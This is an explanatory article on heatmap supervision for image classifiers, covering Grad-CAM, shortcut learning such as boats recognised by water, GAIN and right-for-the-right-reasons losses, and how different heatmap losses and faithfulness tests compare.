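# Training vision models so that their heatmaps match human-marked evidence

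## Heatmaps, marked evidence and the case for training on them

Heatmap supervision is a family of methods for training image models. In ordinary training, a model gets pictures and their correct labels. These methods add a marking of the part of each picture that holds the evidence for the label. The model's heatmap scores each region of the image by its importance to one output of the model, and the training loss goes up where the heatmap and the marking disagree. The hope is that the model will answer "boat" because of the boat and not the sea around it.

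Names for the approach include model guidance, attention supervision and machine learning from explanations. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) traces it to a 2017 method called "right for the right reasons". That method penalised the input gradient (how fast the output changes when each input value changes slightly) wherever an annotator had marked the input as irrelevant. Later work on photographs has mostly used Grad-CAM heatmaps instead.

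### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, its feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. Filters in early layers detect edges and colours, while those in late layers detect patterns closer to object parts. The grids also get coarser in later layers. In VGG-16, an older network still used in many of these experiments, the last convolutional layer produces 14×14 maps, so each cell corresponds to a fairly large patch of the image.

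The remaining layers turn the feature maps into class scores, one number per class. A final step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities. Grad-CAM uses a class's score before the softmax. It computes the gradient of that score with respect to every cell of every feature map, which is the rate at which the score changes as the cell's value increases. If the gradient at a cell is 3, raising that cell by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03.

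Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, combine these ingredients in two steps. Write y for the class score, Aᵏ for feature map number k, and Z for the number of cells in a map. The first step averages the gradients over each map to get a single weight for it:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

The second step multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together and keeps the positive part:

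heatmap = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ )

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues use it to keep only the features that raise the score for the class in question. Cells with negative totals probably belong to another class in the picture.

A toy case makes this concrete. Suppose a network has only two feature maps, each 2×2:

- A¹ = [[4, 0], [0, 0]], with weight 0.5
- A² = [[0, 0], [0, 2]], with weight 1

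The first map contributes 0.5 × 4 = 2 in the top-left cell, and the second contributes 1 × 2 = 2 in the bottom-right cell. The heatmap is [[2, 0], [0, 2]], so the two corners are rated equally important even though the top-left activation was twice as strong. If the second weight had been −1, the bottom-right total would have been −2, and the ReLU would have set it to 0. The software then stretches the small grid to the size of the photograph and overlays it in colour, which is why Grad-CAM pictures look like soft blobs.

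Many papers call a Grad-CAM heatmap an attention map, a name that can be confused with attention weights. Some networks compute attention weights to weight image regions while producing an answer, whereas a Grad-CAM heatmap is computed afterwards to explain the answer.

### Shortcuts, and why ordinary training leaves them alone

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where people will use the model. For example, water can be a shortcut for recognising boats, because boats in photographs nearly always sit on water. In *Tell Me Where to Look*, which introduced guided attention inference (an early way of training Grad-CAM maps directly), Li, Wu and colleagues (2018) tested how this shortcut affects a classifier with ordinary training. They trained the classifier on Pascal VOC, a standard collection of labelled photographs, then collected 100 test images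 from the internet: 50 of boats without water and 50 of water without boats.

The classifier scored 83% on the usual validation images, but it recognised the boat in only 42% of the pictures without water and answered "boat" for 70% of the pictures of water alone. Its overall accuracy on these 100 images was 36%, worse than a coin flip. This is a small test of one class, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the classifier relied heavily on water.

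Training didn't fix this because the usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, doesn't depend on where the evidence is. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If every boat in the training set floats and no other picture contains water, a model that depends on hulls and a model that depends on water can both reach p = 0.99 on every boat, for a loss of about 0.01. Training changes a model only to lower the loss, so it can't favor the one that depends on hulls. Li and colleagues write that the training has "no incentive to focus attention only on the foreground class".

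Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that training favours a shortcut over the intended feature when the shortcut is easier to learn. A network trained with cross-entropy tends to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and the standard optimisers also favour simple functions.

The usual test doesn't catch the problem either, because the test images normally come from the same pool as the training images. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy task of telling stars from moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small fully connected network learned the positions and ignored the shapes. It did very well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing once the positions changed. The images with changed positions are an example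 of shifted test data (also called out-of-distribution data), meaning images or questions put together so that the training shortcuts no longer hold. Shortcuts don't reliably disappear as a dataset grows either, since a larger collection of boat photographs is still mostly boats on water.

Researchers first used heatmaps to diagnose models. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using 250 images of each from a search engine. It reached only 82% accuracy on their test set, and its Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images the same, a retrained model reached 90% on a more balanced test set.

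That repair changed the data, and someone had to find the missing kinds of picture. Li and colleagues think this is often the harder route, because it may not be obvious how to balance a dataset, while it is usually easy to point at the object. Heatmap training tries to use people's marks showing where the object is.

### Marking the evidence

An annotation mask marks the image region that holds the relevant evidence. In its simplest form, it is a grid with 1 for evidence and 0 for everything else. The cheapest common kind is the bounding box, a rectangle around the object. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) chose boxes for this reason in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*. However, a box also includes some background, such as the water next to a boat's hull.

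Outlines, or segmentation masks, follow the edge of the object pixel by pixel and used to be very slow to make. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *CAMAL* that many datasets now include them and that recent segmentation tools have made them much less work to make.

A third kind of mask records where people looked. Eye tracking can record this but is expensive at scale, so Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) found a substitute. Their paper, *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, studies the task of answering written questions about images. They showed online workers a blurred image with a question and had them sharpen parts of it by rubbing with the mouse. In the version that worked best, workers also saw the answer and had to sharpen as little as possible while still letting somebody else answer the question. A second group, who saw only the partly sharpened images, got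 78.7% of the questions right, against 80.0% with the originals.

The resulting maps cover 58,475 training pairs of question and image, and later served as the target for human importance-aware tuning, a method for question-answering models. Such a map depends on the question, unlike an object outline. For "What type is the surface?" people sharpened the floor, and for "Which game is being played?" they sharpened the player and the racket. Maps from different workers also varied for the same question, with an average rank correlation of 0.623, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the image regions. *CheXthought* (2026) applies the same general idea to medicine, with records of where radiologists looked on chest X-rays.

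"Human-marked" is sometimes a loose description. *Learning to Look* (2025), for example, gets its masks from a model that links images and text, not from people.

Whatever the source of the mask, the training recipe that Rao and colleagues describe is the same:

total loss = classification loss + λ × heatmap loss

The heatmap loss penalises disagreement between the heatmap and the mask, and λ sets how much it counts. This works because Grad-CAM is differentiable, meaning that the optimiser can calculate how a small change to any weight in the network would alter the heatmap, just as it can for the class score. The extra calculation slows training, but the finished model needs no masks.

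Suppose the top-left cell in the toy case covers water, the bottom-right cell covers the boat, and the mask marks only the boat. The heatmap [[2, 0], [0, 2]] then has half its total inside the mask. If training cuts the first map's weight from 0.5 to 0.1, the heatmap becomes [[0.4, 0], [0, 2]], and the share inside the mask rises to 83%.

### Reliance, plausibility and faithfulness

The numbers in that toy case describe the heatmap. They don't show whether the model stopped using the water, so it helps to have separate terms for what the heatmap highlights and what the model uses.

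A model relies on a part of its input if changing that part changes its output. For example, it relies on the water around a boat if painting over the water makes the boat score drop sharply, but it does not rely on a gull on the mast if painting over the gull leaves the score unchanged.

The other two terms, plausibility and faithfulness, describe heatmaps. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished them for language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, but the distinction also applies to vision models. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. When annotation masks are available, it can be measured by how closely the heatmap agrees with the human annotation. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process behind the model's output. For a heatmap, that means how correctly it shows what the model relies on. Hundal and colleagues make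 a similar distinction under other names, using "attention alignment" for agreement with the mask.

Jacovi and Goldberg insist that human judgement can't measure faithfulness, because a person who already knew what the model was using wouldn't need the explanation. They also suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but wrong account of the model's reasons.

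Tests of faithfulness therefore change the input. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of an image one at a time, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared these changes with the heatmap. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, an older method. Other tests delete the highest-scoring regions and measure how the output changes. These tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

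A heatmap can be both plausible and unfaithful. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) showed this in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* with a network in which they permanently set some connections to zero, so that nothing in the bottom 24% of the image could affect the output. The network still classified reasonably well, with 66.5% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, against 71.5% for the same design with those connections intact. They then gave it pictures of two animals of the same species, one in the upper part of the image and one in the bottom strip.

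Grad-CAM also put positive scores on the bottom strip, which made up about 22% of the heatmap as measured by vector length. An annotator asked to mark the animals would mark both, so the scores on the lower animal bring the heatmap closer to the human mask. But those scores are false as an account of the model, because the lower animal could not have influenced its answer.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, had already traced this kind of error to the averaging step. The toy case shows how it happens. The first feature map, [[4, 0], [0, 0]], had weight 0.5, which is the average of gradients such as [[0, 2], [0, 0]]. With those gradients, a small change in the top-left cell has no effect on the score, but Grad-CAM still multiplies the whole map by 0.5 and puts a 2 in that cell. Their alternative, HiResCAM,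 multiplies each cell by its own gradient, so the top-left cell gets 4 × 0 = 0.

Grad-CAM can also make the opposite error and leave out regions the model used. In one example, its map for "potted plant" highlights only the plant, while HiResCAM shows that other parts of the picture also contributed.

### The argument for heatmap training

Papers tend to state the case for these methods in a sentence or two. Li and colleagues write that with supervised maps the prediction "is based on the areas which we expect the network to focus on". Hundal and colleagues say that their loss biases the model to rely on the marked regions. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

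1. The heatmap shows what the model uses.
2. Lowering the heatmap loss changes that use, and not only the map.
3. The change made on annotated images holds on other images.
4. The marked region holds the evidence the model ought to use.

Therefore the model will rely on the right evidence, and it will do better when shortcuts fail.

Premise 1 is a claim of faithfulness. Ghitu and colleagues describe it as an assumption that methods of this kind share.

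Premise 2 is a separate claim. A thermometer can measure a room's temperature accurately, but a person can still lower the reading by holding an ice cube against the bulb. Similarly, a heatmap might be accurate for models not trained on heatmaps, but lose that accuracy once training optimises the heatmap directly.

Premise 3 matters because masks are scarce. In Li and colleagues' experiments, only 1 to 10% of the training labels were pixel masks, and Rao and colleagues tried annotating as little as 1% of the images. Even if every training image had a mask, the change would still have to carry over to new images when the model is used.

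Premise 4 is about the task and the annotators, so examining the network can't settle it. If a box includes water, or a radiologist looked at something irrelevant, a model that follows the mask perfectly will rely on the wrong thing.

If all four premises are true, a model that stops relying on water to recognise boats should do better on images such as a boat in a car park. Its accuracy on ordinary test images could still stay flat or even drop, because water does predict boats in most photographs.

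## Supervising Grad-CAM directly: guided attention inference

The boat classifier that relied on water was the baseline for the Guided Attention Inference Network, or GAIN. Li and colleagues built GAIN partly to fix such shortcuts and partly to get better object outlines from labels that take little effort to produce. GAIN uses the Grad-CAM map in the training loss in two ways. The first, which needs no masks, erases whatever the heatmap highlights and raises the loss if the network still recognises the object in what's left. The second compares the heatmap with a mask.

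### Erasing what the heatmap highlights

A classifier trained only on labels needs just enough evidence to answer. Its heatmap therefore often covers the most distinctive part of an object, say a cat's face, and leaves out the rest. Li and colleagues wanted a map of the whole cat, and they tried to get it from the network itself, which they call self-guidance. For each training photograph it works like this:

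1. The network classifies the photograph as usual, which gives the classification loss.
2. For each class in the photograph's label, the software computes a Grad-CAM map from the last convolutional layer.
3. A sigmoid function turns the heatmap into a soft mask, with values near 1 where the heatmap is high and near 0 where it is low.
4. The software uses the soft mask to blank out the highlighted regions.
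5. The erased photograph goes through the same network, with the same parameters. The class score that comes out is the "attention mining" loss.

Write A for the heatmap, I for the image, σ for the threshold, s for the steepness of the sigmoid, n for the number of classes in the label and y for the class score. Then:

soft mask T = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(A − σ)))

erased image = I − T × I

mining loss = (1/n) Σ_c y_c(image erased for class c)

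Li and colleagues add this to the classification loss with a weight of 1. They don't report the threshold σ or the steepness s. With σ = 1 and s = 10, the toy heatmap [[2, 0], [0, 2]] gives a soft mask of almost exactly [[1, 0], [0, 1]], so the erased picture keeps only its top-right and bottom-left quarters. A hard cut-off would erase the same quarters, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so training couldn't use it to adjust the heatmap.

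Suppose the heatmap covers a boat's hull but not its sails. The erased picture still shows the sails, so the network still gives it a high boat score and the mining loss is high. If the heatmap grows to cover the sails, the next erased picture contains no boat and the loss falls.

The loss can also fall in unintended ways. The network could keep the same heatmap and stop counting sails as evidence for a boat. Or the heatmap could spread over the whole photograph, so that erasing the highlighted area leaves a blank picture with no evidence for any class. Li and colleagues write that training on both losses together prevents the network from erasing everything, but they don't test this claim separately. It isn't obvious why it would be true, because the classification loss depends on the scores and not on how much of the picture the heatmap covers. They also report no trouble with convergence,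 and the total loss fell by about 90% after one pass through the training data and 98% after 15.

### Adding masks

Self-guidance cannot separate a boat from the water under it. If water raises the boat score, water left in the erased picture raises the mining loss, and extending the heatmap over the water lowers that loss. So self-guidance makes the heatmap cover everything the network uses, and moving it onto the right evidence requires outside supervision.

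For images that have a mask H, Li and colleagues add the squared difference between heatmap and mask, summed here over the cells:

heatmap loss = (1/n) Σ_c (A_c − H_c)²

If the boat and the water in the toy case swap cells, so that the boat is in the top left and the water is in the bottom right, the mask is [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and the heatmap is still [[2, 0], [0, 2]]. The top-left cell contributes (2 − 1)² = 1 and the bottom-right cell contributes (2 − 0)² = 4. The other two cells match the mask and contribute 0, so the total is 5.

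The loss pushes the water cell towards 0, as intended, but it also pushes the boat cell down from 2 towards 1. Grad-CAM values have no fixed scale, and the equation compares them directly with a mask of zeros and ones, so a heatmap in exactly the right place can still have a large loss. A marked cell can also get stuck at 0 if its total is negative before the ReLU, because the ReLU then blocks the gradient that would raise it.

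The full sum is:

total loss = classification loss + 1 × mining loss + 10 × heatmap loss

The last two terms interact, which matters for the results below. Once the masks have moved the heatmap onto the boat, the erased picture shows water with no boat, and the mining loss lowers the network's boat score for that picture. In effect, the network now trains on examples that break the shortcut. Changing the input this way directly affects how much the network relies on the water, so it would help even if Grad-CAM were a poor guide to what the network had been using.

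*Guided Attention Inference Network* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2019), an extended version of the paper, added a loss for bounding boxes, which take about a fifteenth of the time to draw. The heatmap's target is zero outside the box and a saliency map inside it. The saliency map estimates which pixels belong to the foreground, so the loss doesn't reward the heatmap for filling the corners of the box.

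### Differentiating through a heatmap

To lower the heatmap loss, the optimiser has to know how each network parameter affects the heatmap. Each feature map enters the heatmap as a product, αₖAᵏ, so a small parameter change has two effects:

change in αₖAᵏ = αₖ × (change in Aᵏ) + Aᵏ × (change in αₖ)

Ordinary backpropagation differentiates the activations Aᵏ. The channel weight αₖ is harder because it is an average of gradients, so differentiating it gives a second-order derivative. The software has to record the first gradient calculation and then differentiate through it. In the PyTorch library, this requires setting `create_graph=True` and uses more memory and time.

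In ReLU networks, the second-order gradient can be zero. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so a small change to its input usually doesn't change its slope. *Computing Second Order Gradients*, a documentation page for the heatmap library Zennit, gives an example in which the second-order gradient is all zeros for every image. The page suggests replacing ReLU with Softplus, a smoothed version of it.

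But that example differentiates with respect to the input, whereas heatmap training differentiates with respect to the network's parameters. Suppose the score is y = vA, where v is a parameter in a later layer. The gradient of y with respect to A is v, so it doesn't depend on A but changes one for one with v. So in a ReLU network, the second-order part of the calculation can still train the layers after the heatmap layer.

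If the software treats the channel weights as constants, those later layers get no gradient from the heatmap loss. In the toy case, training could then lower the loss only by changing the activations, not by cutting a feature map's weight, which is how the heatmap moved off the water in the first toy example.

When the channel weights are free to change, a step that reduces the squared difference can also reduce the boat's share of the heatmap. The weights are 0.5 on the boat's map and 1 on the water's, and the slope of the loss is 8 for both. If the optimiser could adjust them directly, a step of 0.05 times the slope would give weights of 0.1 and 0.6 and a heatmap of [[0.4, 0], [0, 1.2]]. The loss would drop from 5 to 1.8, but the boat's share would fall from a half to a quarter. Later steps would raise the boat cell again, since it would now be below its target.

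Li and colleagues do not make clear which version they used. After defining the channel weights, they write that "we do not update parameters of the network after obtaining" them by backpropagation. This could mean only that the optimiser updates the network after the full loss is computed, as in normal training. It could also mean that they held the channel weights constant. The 2019 version of the paper repeats the sentence without explaining it.

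Two recent papers specify whether they differentiate through the Grad-CAM weights. *Learning from the Right Regions* (Faruqui and Dubey, 2026) keeps the second-order part of the gradient for a convolutional network but holds the weights constant for three transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches). *Learning To Focus* (Hossain, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) holds them constant throughout.

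### Segmentation results

Most of the 2018 experiments concern segmentation, the task of giving every pixel a class. Pixel labels are expensive, so Li and colleagues trained a VGG classifier with GAIN on 10,582 Pascal VOC 2012 images using image-level labels. They then used the heatmap pixels that scored above 20% of the maximum as rough object locations to train a separate segmentation network with SEC, an existing method.

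The measure is mean intersection over union (IoU). For each class, it divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions by their combined area, then averages over the 20 object classes and the background. On the validation set, SEC alone scored 50.7, and SEC with heatmaps from self-guidance scored 55.3. Using masks to train the heatmaps as well raised the score to 58.3 with 200 masks and 60.5 with 1,464. The segmentation network was not trained on those masks.

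These scores show that the heatmaps became more plausible, in that they outline objects better, but they don't show what the classifier relied on. The comparison is also a little loose, because Li and colleagues took their background regions from a separate network that makes saliency maps and don't say whether the 50.7 baseline did the same.

With a newer segmentation network, Li and colleagues reached 59.4 in 2019 with self-guidance alone, 62.6 with 1,464 boxes and 64.1 with 1,464 pixel masks. The boxes gave about two-thirds of the gain from masks and took far less work to draw. All these scores are now out of date, but the comparisons between them are still informative.

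### Boats without water

Li and colleagues then took the same classifiers and ran them on the 100 internet photographs of boats without water and water without boats. Here are the percentages they got right:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Self-guidance only | 200 masks (9 of boats) | 400 masks (23 of boats) | 1,464 masks (78 of boats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual VOC validation | 83 | 90 | 93 | 93 | 94 |
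| Boats without water | 42 | 48 | 64 | 74 | 84 |
| Water without boats | 30 | 62 | 68 | 76 | 84 |
| All 100 shifted images | 36 | 55 | 66 | 75 | 84 |

The 2018 paper labels the last three columns only by their number of boat masks (9, 23 and 78), which makes the method seem to need very few masks. The 2019 version explains that the full sets contained 200, 400 and 1,464 masks across all the classes.

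This experiment does test what the classifier relies on, because the test images show boats without water and water without boats. When trained with all the masks, the classifier recognised 42 of the 50 boats without water, up from 21, and its false alarms on water fell from 35 to 8. Those changes are too large to be sampling noise, even in a test this small. Accuracy on the ordinary validation images also rose, even though the classifier relied less on the water.

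Self-guidance alone gave more mixed results. It sharply reduced false alarms on water, but the network recognized only three more of the boats on dry land, which could easily be chance. Li and colleagues think the network had learned to look for boat and water together, so water alone was no longer enough. The mining loss may even have held back recognition of boats on land. If the heatmap initially highlights the water, erasing that region leaves a boat with no water around it, and the loss lowers the boat score for that kind of picture.

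The 2019 paper also reports segmentation scores by class. Self-guidance raised the IoU for boats from 27.6 to 49.1, one of the largest gains for any class. The maps therefore produced much better outlines of boats, but the classifier still missed more than half of the boats that weren't on water.

The full method gives a good reliance result, but this can't be credited to the heatmap loss alone. The mining loss was also active, and it probably exposed the network to images of water with the boats erased. No version of the boat experiment used masks without erasing.

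### Cameras and workpieces

A test on industrial cameras comes closer to isolating the effect of the heatmap loss. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell which of two ways a camera was facing. The camera's shape is highly symmetric, so only gaps and small markers on its surface distinguish the two orientations. They used 350 training images for each orientation and drew boxes around these details in 20 of each.

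One set of 100 test images had the same kind of background and viewpoint as the training images, and another 100 had different ones. The ordinary network scored close to 100% on the familiar set and close to 50% on the other, about what guessing would give. The network trained with the boxes classified every image in both sets correctly.

The 2019 version adds that this network had only a classification part and a part for the boxes, with no erasing, so the gain is hard to explain unless the heatmap loss changed what the network used. A network that gets 100 out of 100 right against new backgrounds, on an object with so few distinguishing marks, is almost certainly using those marks. This is the paper's best evidence for premise 2, that lowering the heatmap loss changes what the model uses and not only the map. But the test covers only one object and a two-way choice, and Li and colleagues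 call the work "toy experiments" in a figure caption. They also didn't try boxes in the wrong places, so the test doesn't show how much the result depended on where the boxes were.

The 2019 paper adds a harder case, in which a network had to classify a workpiece as turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The 6,118 training images came from an office, and the 2,059 test images came from inside the factory machine where the system would run. An ordinary DenseNet, a newer design than VGG, classified 42.3% of the test images correctly. Accuracy rose to 59.0% with boxes on 60 training images and to 73.0% with boxes on 120.

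That is a large gain from drawing so few boxes, and nobody constructed the shift to suit the method. But Li and colleagues report that the boxes moved the heatmaps towards the workpiece whether or not the prediction was correct. In the four examples they print, the network trained with 60 boxes gets two of the orientations wrong, so focusing on the workpiece was evidently not enough to identify its orientation.

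### How researchers use the method now

Later work has mostly kept the comparison with a mask and dropped the erasing. *Lesion-Specific Prediction with Discriminator-Based Supervised Guided Attention Module Enabled GANs* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022) uses the squared-difference loss to train a network that scores how real predicted brain scans look. Multiple sclerosis lesions are tiny, and the usual coarse heatmap would have blurred them, so Wang and colleagues chose layers that keep more detail. They left the heatmap loss off for the first 100 passes through the data, then gradually raised its weight to 10.

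Medical imaging is still a common setting. Hossain and colleagues take their masks from a segmentation model, and their loss is positive only when the average heatmap value is higher outside the mask than inside. *Learning to Look* trains a heatmap to match the distribution of a machine-made heatmap. Outside medicine, *Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization* (2026) cites GAIN as a precedent and applies the idea to defects in manufactured parts.

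Faruqui and Dubey work with chest X-rays that can show up to 14 abnormalities at once. Their earlier paper, *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026), trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each abnormality. Their newer paper trains a single network. For each abnormality present, it computes a heatmap and compares it only with the boxes for that abnormality. The loss is the share of the strongest heatmap values that falls outside the boxes, so the heatmap's scale no longer affects it.

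None of these medical methods includes the erasing step, so GAIN's camera result is a better precedent for them than its boat result. Faruqui and Dubey mainly improved the heatmaps. For their convolutional network, the share of the heatmap inside the boxes rose from 14% to 62.5%, while F1, a classification score that balances missed findings against false alarms, rose from 0.690 to 0.692. For one of the transformers, the share rose from 6% to 40% and F1 fell from 0.632 to 0.618. They trained each version once, so differences in F1 this small could be noise.

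The test X-rays came from the same collection as the training ones, so a network could change which regions it relies on without changing its F1. A flat F1 therefore doesn't show that the networks still use the wrong regions. Faruqui and Dubey used Grad-CAM both to train the networks and to measure the improvement in alignment, and they caution that better alignment alone doesn't show that the heatmaps mark the regions that cause the predictions.

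## What different heatmap losses reward

GAIN's squared-difference loss sets a target for the whole heatmap. The oldest method in the family, from *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017), constrains the heatmap only outside the mask.

### Penalising gradients outside the mask

Their heatmap is the input gradient, which has a value for every pixel and not just for each cell of a coarse grid. Write M for the mask (1 for evidence, 0 elsewhere), x_d for the value of pixel d and p_k for the probability of class k. For each image, the penalty is:

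right-reasons loss = Σ_d [ (1 − M_d) × ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p_k ]²

The factor 1 − M_d is 0 inside the mask, so the penalty includes only gradients outside it. Training adds λ times this penalty to the cross-entropy loss, along with a standard penalty on large parameters.

The inner sum runs over every class, which matters once the network is confident. Suppose there are two classes, the correct one has probability 0.99, and brightening an irrelevant pixel raises the correct class's score lead at a rate of 2. The log probability of the correct class rises at a rate of only 0.02 because it is close to its maximum. But the log probability of the wrong class falls at a rate of 1.98, so the network's dependence on the pixel still shows up in the sum. Ross and colleagues report only that summing gave slightly more stable results.

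They also considered making the gradients large inside the mask, but decided against it because gradients on relevant pixels should often be small when an image is far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

Their case for the method treats premises 1 and 2 as one. They argue that if explanations faithfully describe what a model does, then constraining the explanations should change what the model does.

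Ross and colleagues' first test used 5×5-pixel colour images that a network could classify by either of two rules. In one class, the four corner pixels had the same colour and the three top-middle pixels all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. With ordinary training, the network learned the corner rule every time. When they penalised gradients in the corners, it switched to the top-middle rule, although the images and labels were the same. The switch took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough if every training batch included some of them.

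The second test, Decoy MNIST, adds a shortcut to a standard set of handwritten digits. Each image has a small grey square in a random corner. The shade of the square indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. A small network with two hidden layers reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images. The same network scores 96% on the ordinary digits, and it returned to about that level when the penalty covered the grey squares. It could hardly have done so while still relying on the shades, so this is good evidence for premise 2. But the conditions were ideal, because every training image had a mask that covered exactly the shortcut.

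λ is hard to set because validation images that contain the same shortcut as the training images favour a λ that doesn't remove it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the penalty and the cross-entropy are about equal in size. When they made λ much larger, the network did no better than guessing. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) adds that the two terms can pull the parameters in different directions and leave training stuck at a poor solution.

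Training can also lower the penalty by making the network less sensitive to everything. This seems to have happened in Ghitu and colleagues' experiments on ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion photographs in which bandages can serve as a shortcut. The right-reasons penalty raised accuracy on the worst of several groups of images from 51.7% to 63.0%, but lowered the average over the groups from 82.0% to 72.5%. They found that the network had become insensitive to the relevant regions as well as the irrelevant ones.

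One proposed loss penalises the largest gradient the network could have as the irrelevant pixels vary within a neighbourhood of the image. The version that computes a guaranteed upper bound on this gradient reached 71.5% accuracy on the worst group and 85.4% on average. On Decoy MNIST, its worst-group accuracy was 94.7%, compared with 85.4% for the original penalty.

### Four losses on the same small map

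Rao and colleagues compared four losses that work with any differentiable heatmap. They first divide the heatmap by its largest value, so that its peak is 1. This removes the problem of scale that GAIN's loss had. Write Â for the resulting map, N for the number of cells and |M| for the number of marked cells:

- L1 loss = (1/N) Σ |M − Â|
- per-pixel cross-entropy = −(1/|M|) Σ M log Â
- RRR*, a generalised right-reasons loss = Σ (1 − M) Â²
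- energy loss = −(Σ M Â) / (Σ Â)

The energy loss is the negative of the energy score (EPG), which is the share of a heatmap's total positive value that falls inside the mask. Researchers had previously used this score only to evaluate heatmaps.

The earlier toy heatmap, [[2, 0], [0, 2]], has equal values on the boat in the top left and the water in the bottom right. Dividing by 2 gives [[1, 0], [0, 1]], and the mask is [[1, 0], [0, 0]]. In a second case, the heatmap is on the boat alone, [[1, 0], [0, 0]], but the annotator's loose box also covers a cell of sky, so the mask is [[1, 1], [0, 0]].

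| Loss | Best possible value | Half the heatmap on water | Heatmap on the boat, loose box |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Per-pixel cross-entropy | 0 | 0 | infinite |
| RRR* | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Energy | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |

In the first case, the heatmap differs from the mask only in the water cell, where the error is 1. L1 averages this error over four cells, giving 0.25. Cross-entropy covers only the marked cell, where log 1 = 0, so the loss is 0, its best possible value, even though half the heatmap's total is on the water. RRR* squares the value in the water cell, giving 1. The energy loss is −0.5 because half the total is inside the mask.

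In the second case, the heatmap is where it should be, and RRR* and the energy loss both reach their best values. The L1 penalty for the empty sky cell is 0.25, the same as it was for the water. Cross-entropy is infinite because it includes log 0. If the software replaced the 0 with 0.01 to avoid this, the loss would still be 2.3. L1 and cross-entropy both reward a heatmap for filling the whole box, including the sky.

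RRR* and the energy loss treat faint background differently. Suppose the heatmap has a total of 1 inside the mask, all in one cell, and a total of 1 outside. The energy loss is −0.5 however the outside total is spread. RRR* is 1 if the outside total is all in one cell but 0.1 if it is spread evenly over ten, so RRR* mostly penalises bright spots. RRR* also counts negative values, where the background lowers the class score. The other three losses use only the positive part of the heatmap.

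Dividing by the maximum also means that none of these four losses changes if a network halves all its gradients, whereas Ross and colleagues' original penalty falls to a quarter. A network therefore can't lower these losses just by becoming less sensitive to everything. But a loss can still improve when the network becomes more sensitive to the boat and no less sensitive to the water. If the boat cell in [[2, 0], [0, 2]] grows to 8 and the water cell stays at 2, the energy loss improves from −0.5 to −0.8 and RRR* falls from 1 to about 0.06. Such a network might do better on boats without water and still call a picture of empty sea a boat.

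### Results on ordinary photographs

Rao and colleagues tested the losses on Pascal VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014, two collections of photographs that often contain several kinds of object. They started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, mostly versions of the common convolutional network ResNet-50, and used bounding boxes as masks. To save time, they computed the heatmap loss for only one randomly chosen class in each image.

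Rao and colleagues tried several kinds of heatmap besides Grad-CAM. Input × gradient multiplies each pixel by its gradient. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. B-cos networks are designed so that each pixel's contribution to the score can be calculated directly. They applied the losses to heatmaps at the input, the last convolutional layer and layers in between.

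They trained each combination of heatmap, layer and loss with three values of λ. They measured classification by F1, and heatmaps by energy score and IoU. One network might classify better while another had better heatmaps, so they compared Pareto fronts instead of ranking networks by a single number. A network is on the Pareto front if no other network in the same group does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one.

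The energy loss gave the best energy scores for a given F1, and L1 gave the best IoU. These results are nearly circular, because the energy loss directly optimizes the energy score, and L1 rewards filling the box, as does IoU with a box. Cross-entropy barely changed the heatmaps.

Rao and colleagues also measured how much of the heatmap inside a box fell on the object itself, using VOC test images that have outlines as well as boxes. The energy loss did better than L1 for every network and layer they tested. The energy loss doesn't distinguish the object from the background inside the box, so the preference for the object probably comes from the classification loss, since the object is usually the most useful thing for classification once the heatmap has to stay in the box.

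The choice of heatmap also made a large difference. A B-cos network trained with the energy loss at the input layer reached an energy score of 71.7 with an F1 of 79.4%. The best energy score for an ordinary ResNet-50 was 55.8, with an F1 of 69.0%.

Better heatmaps usually came with some loss in F1. There were exceptions, including a network for integrated gradients that gained 7.2 points in energy score and 1.4 in F1. Rao and colleagues expected the trade-off because background clues still help with classifying these test photographs.

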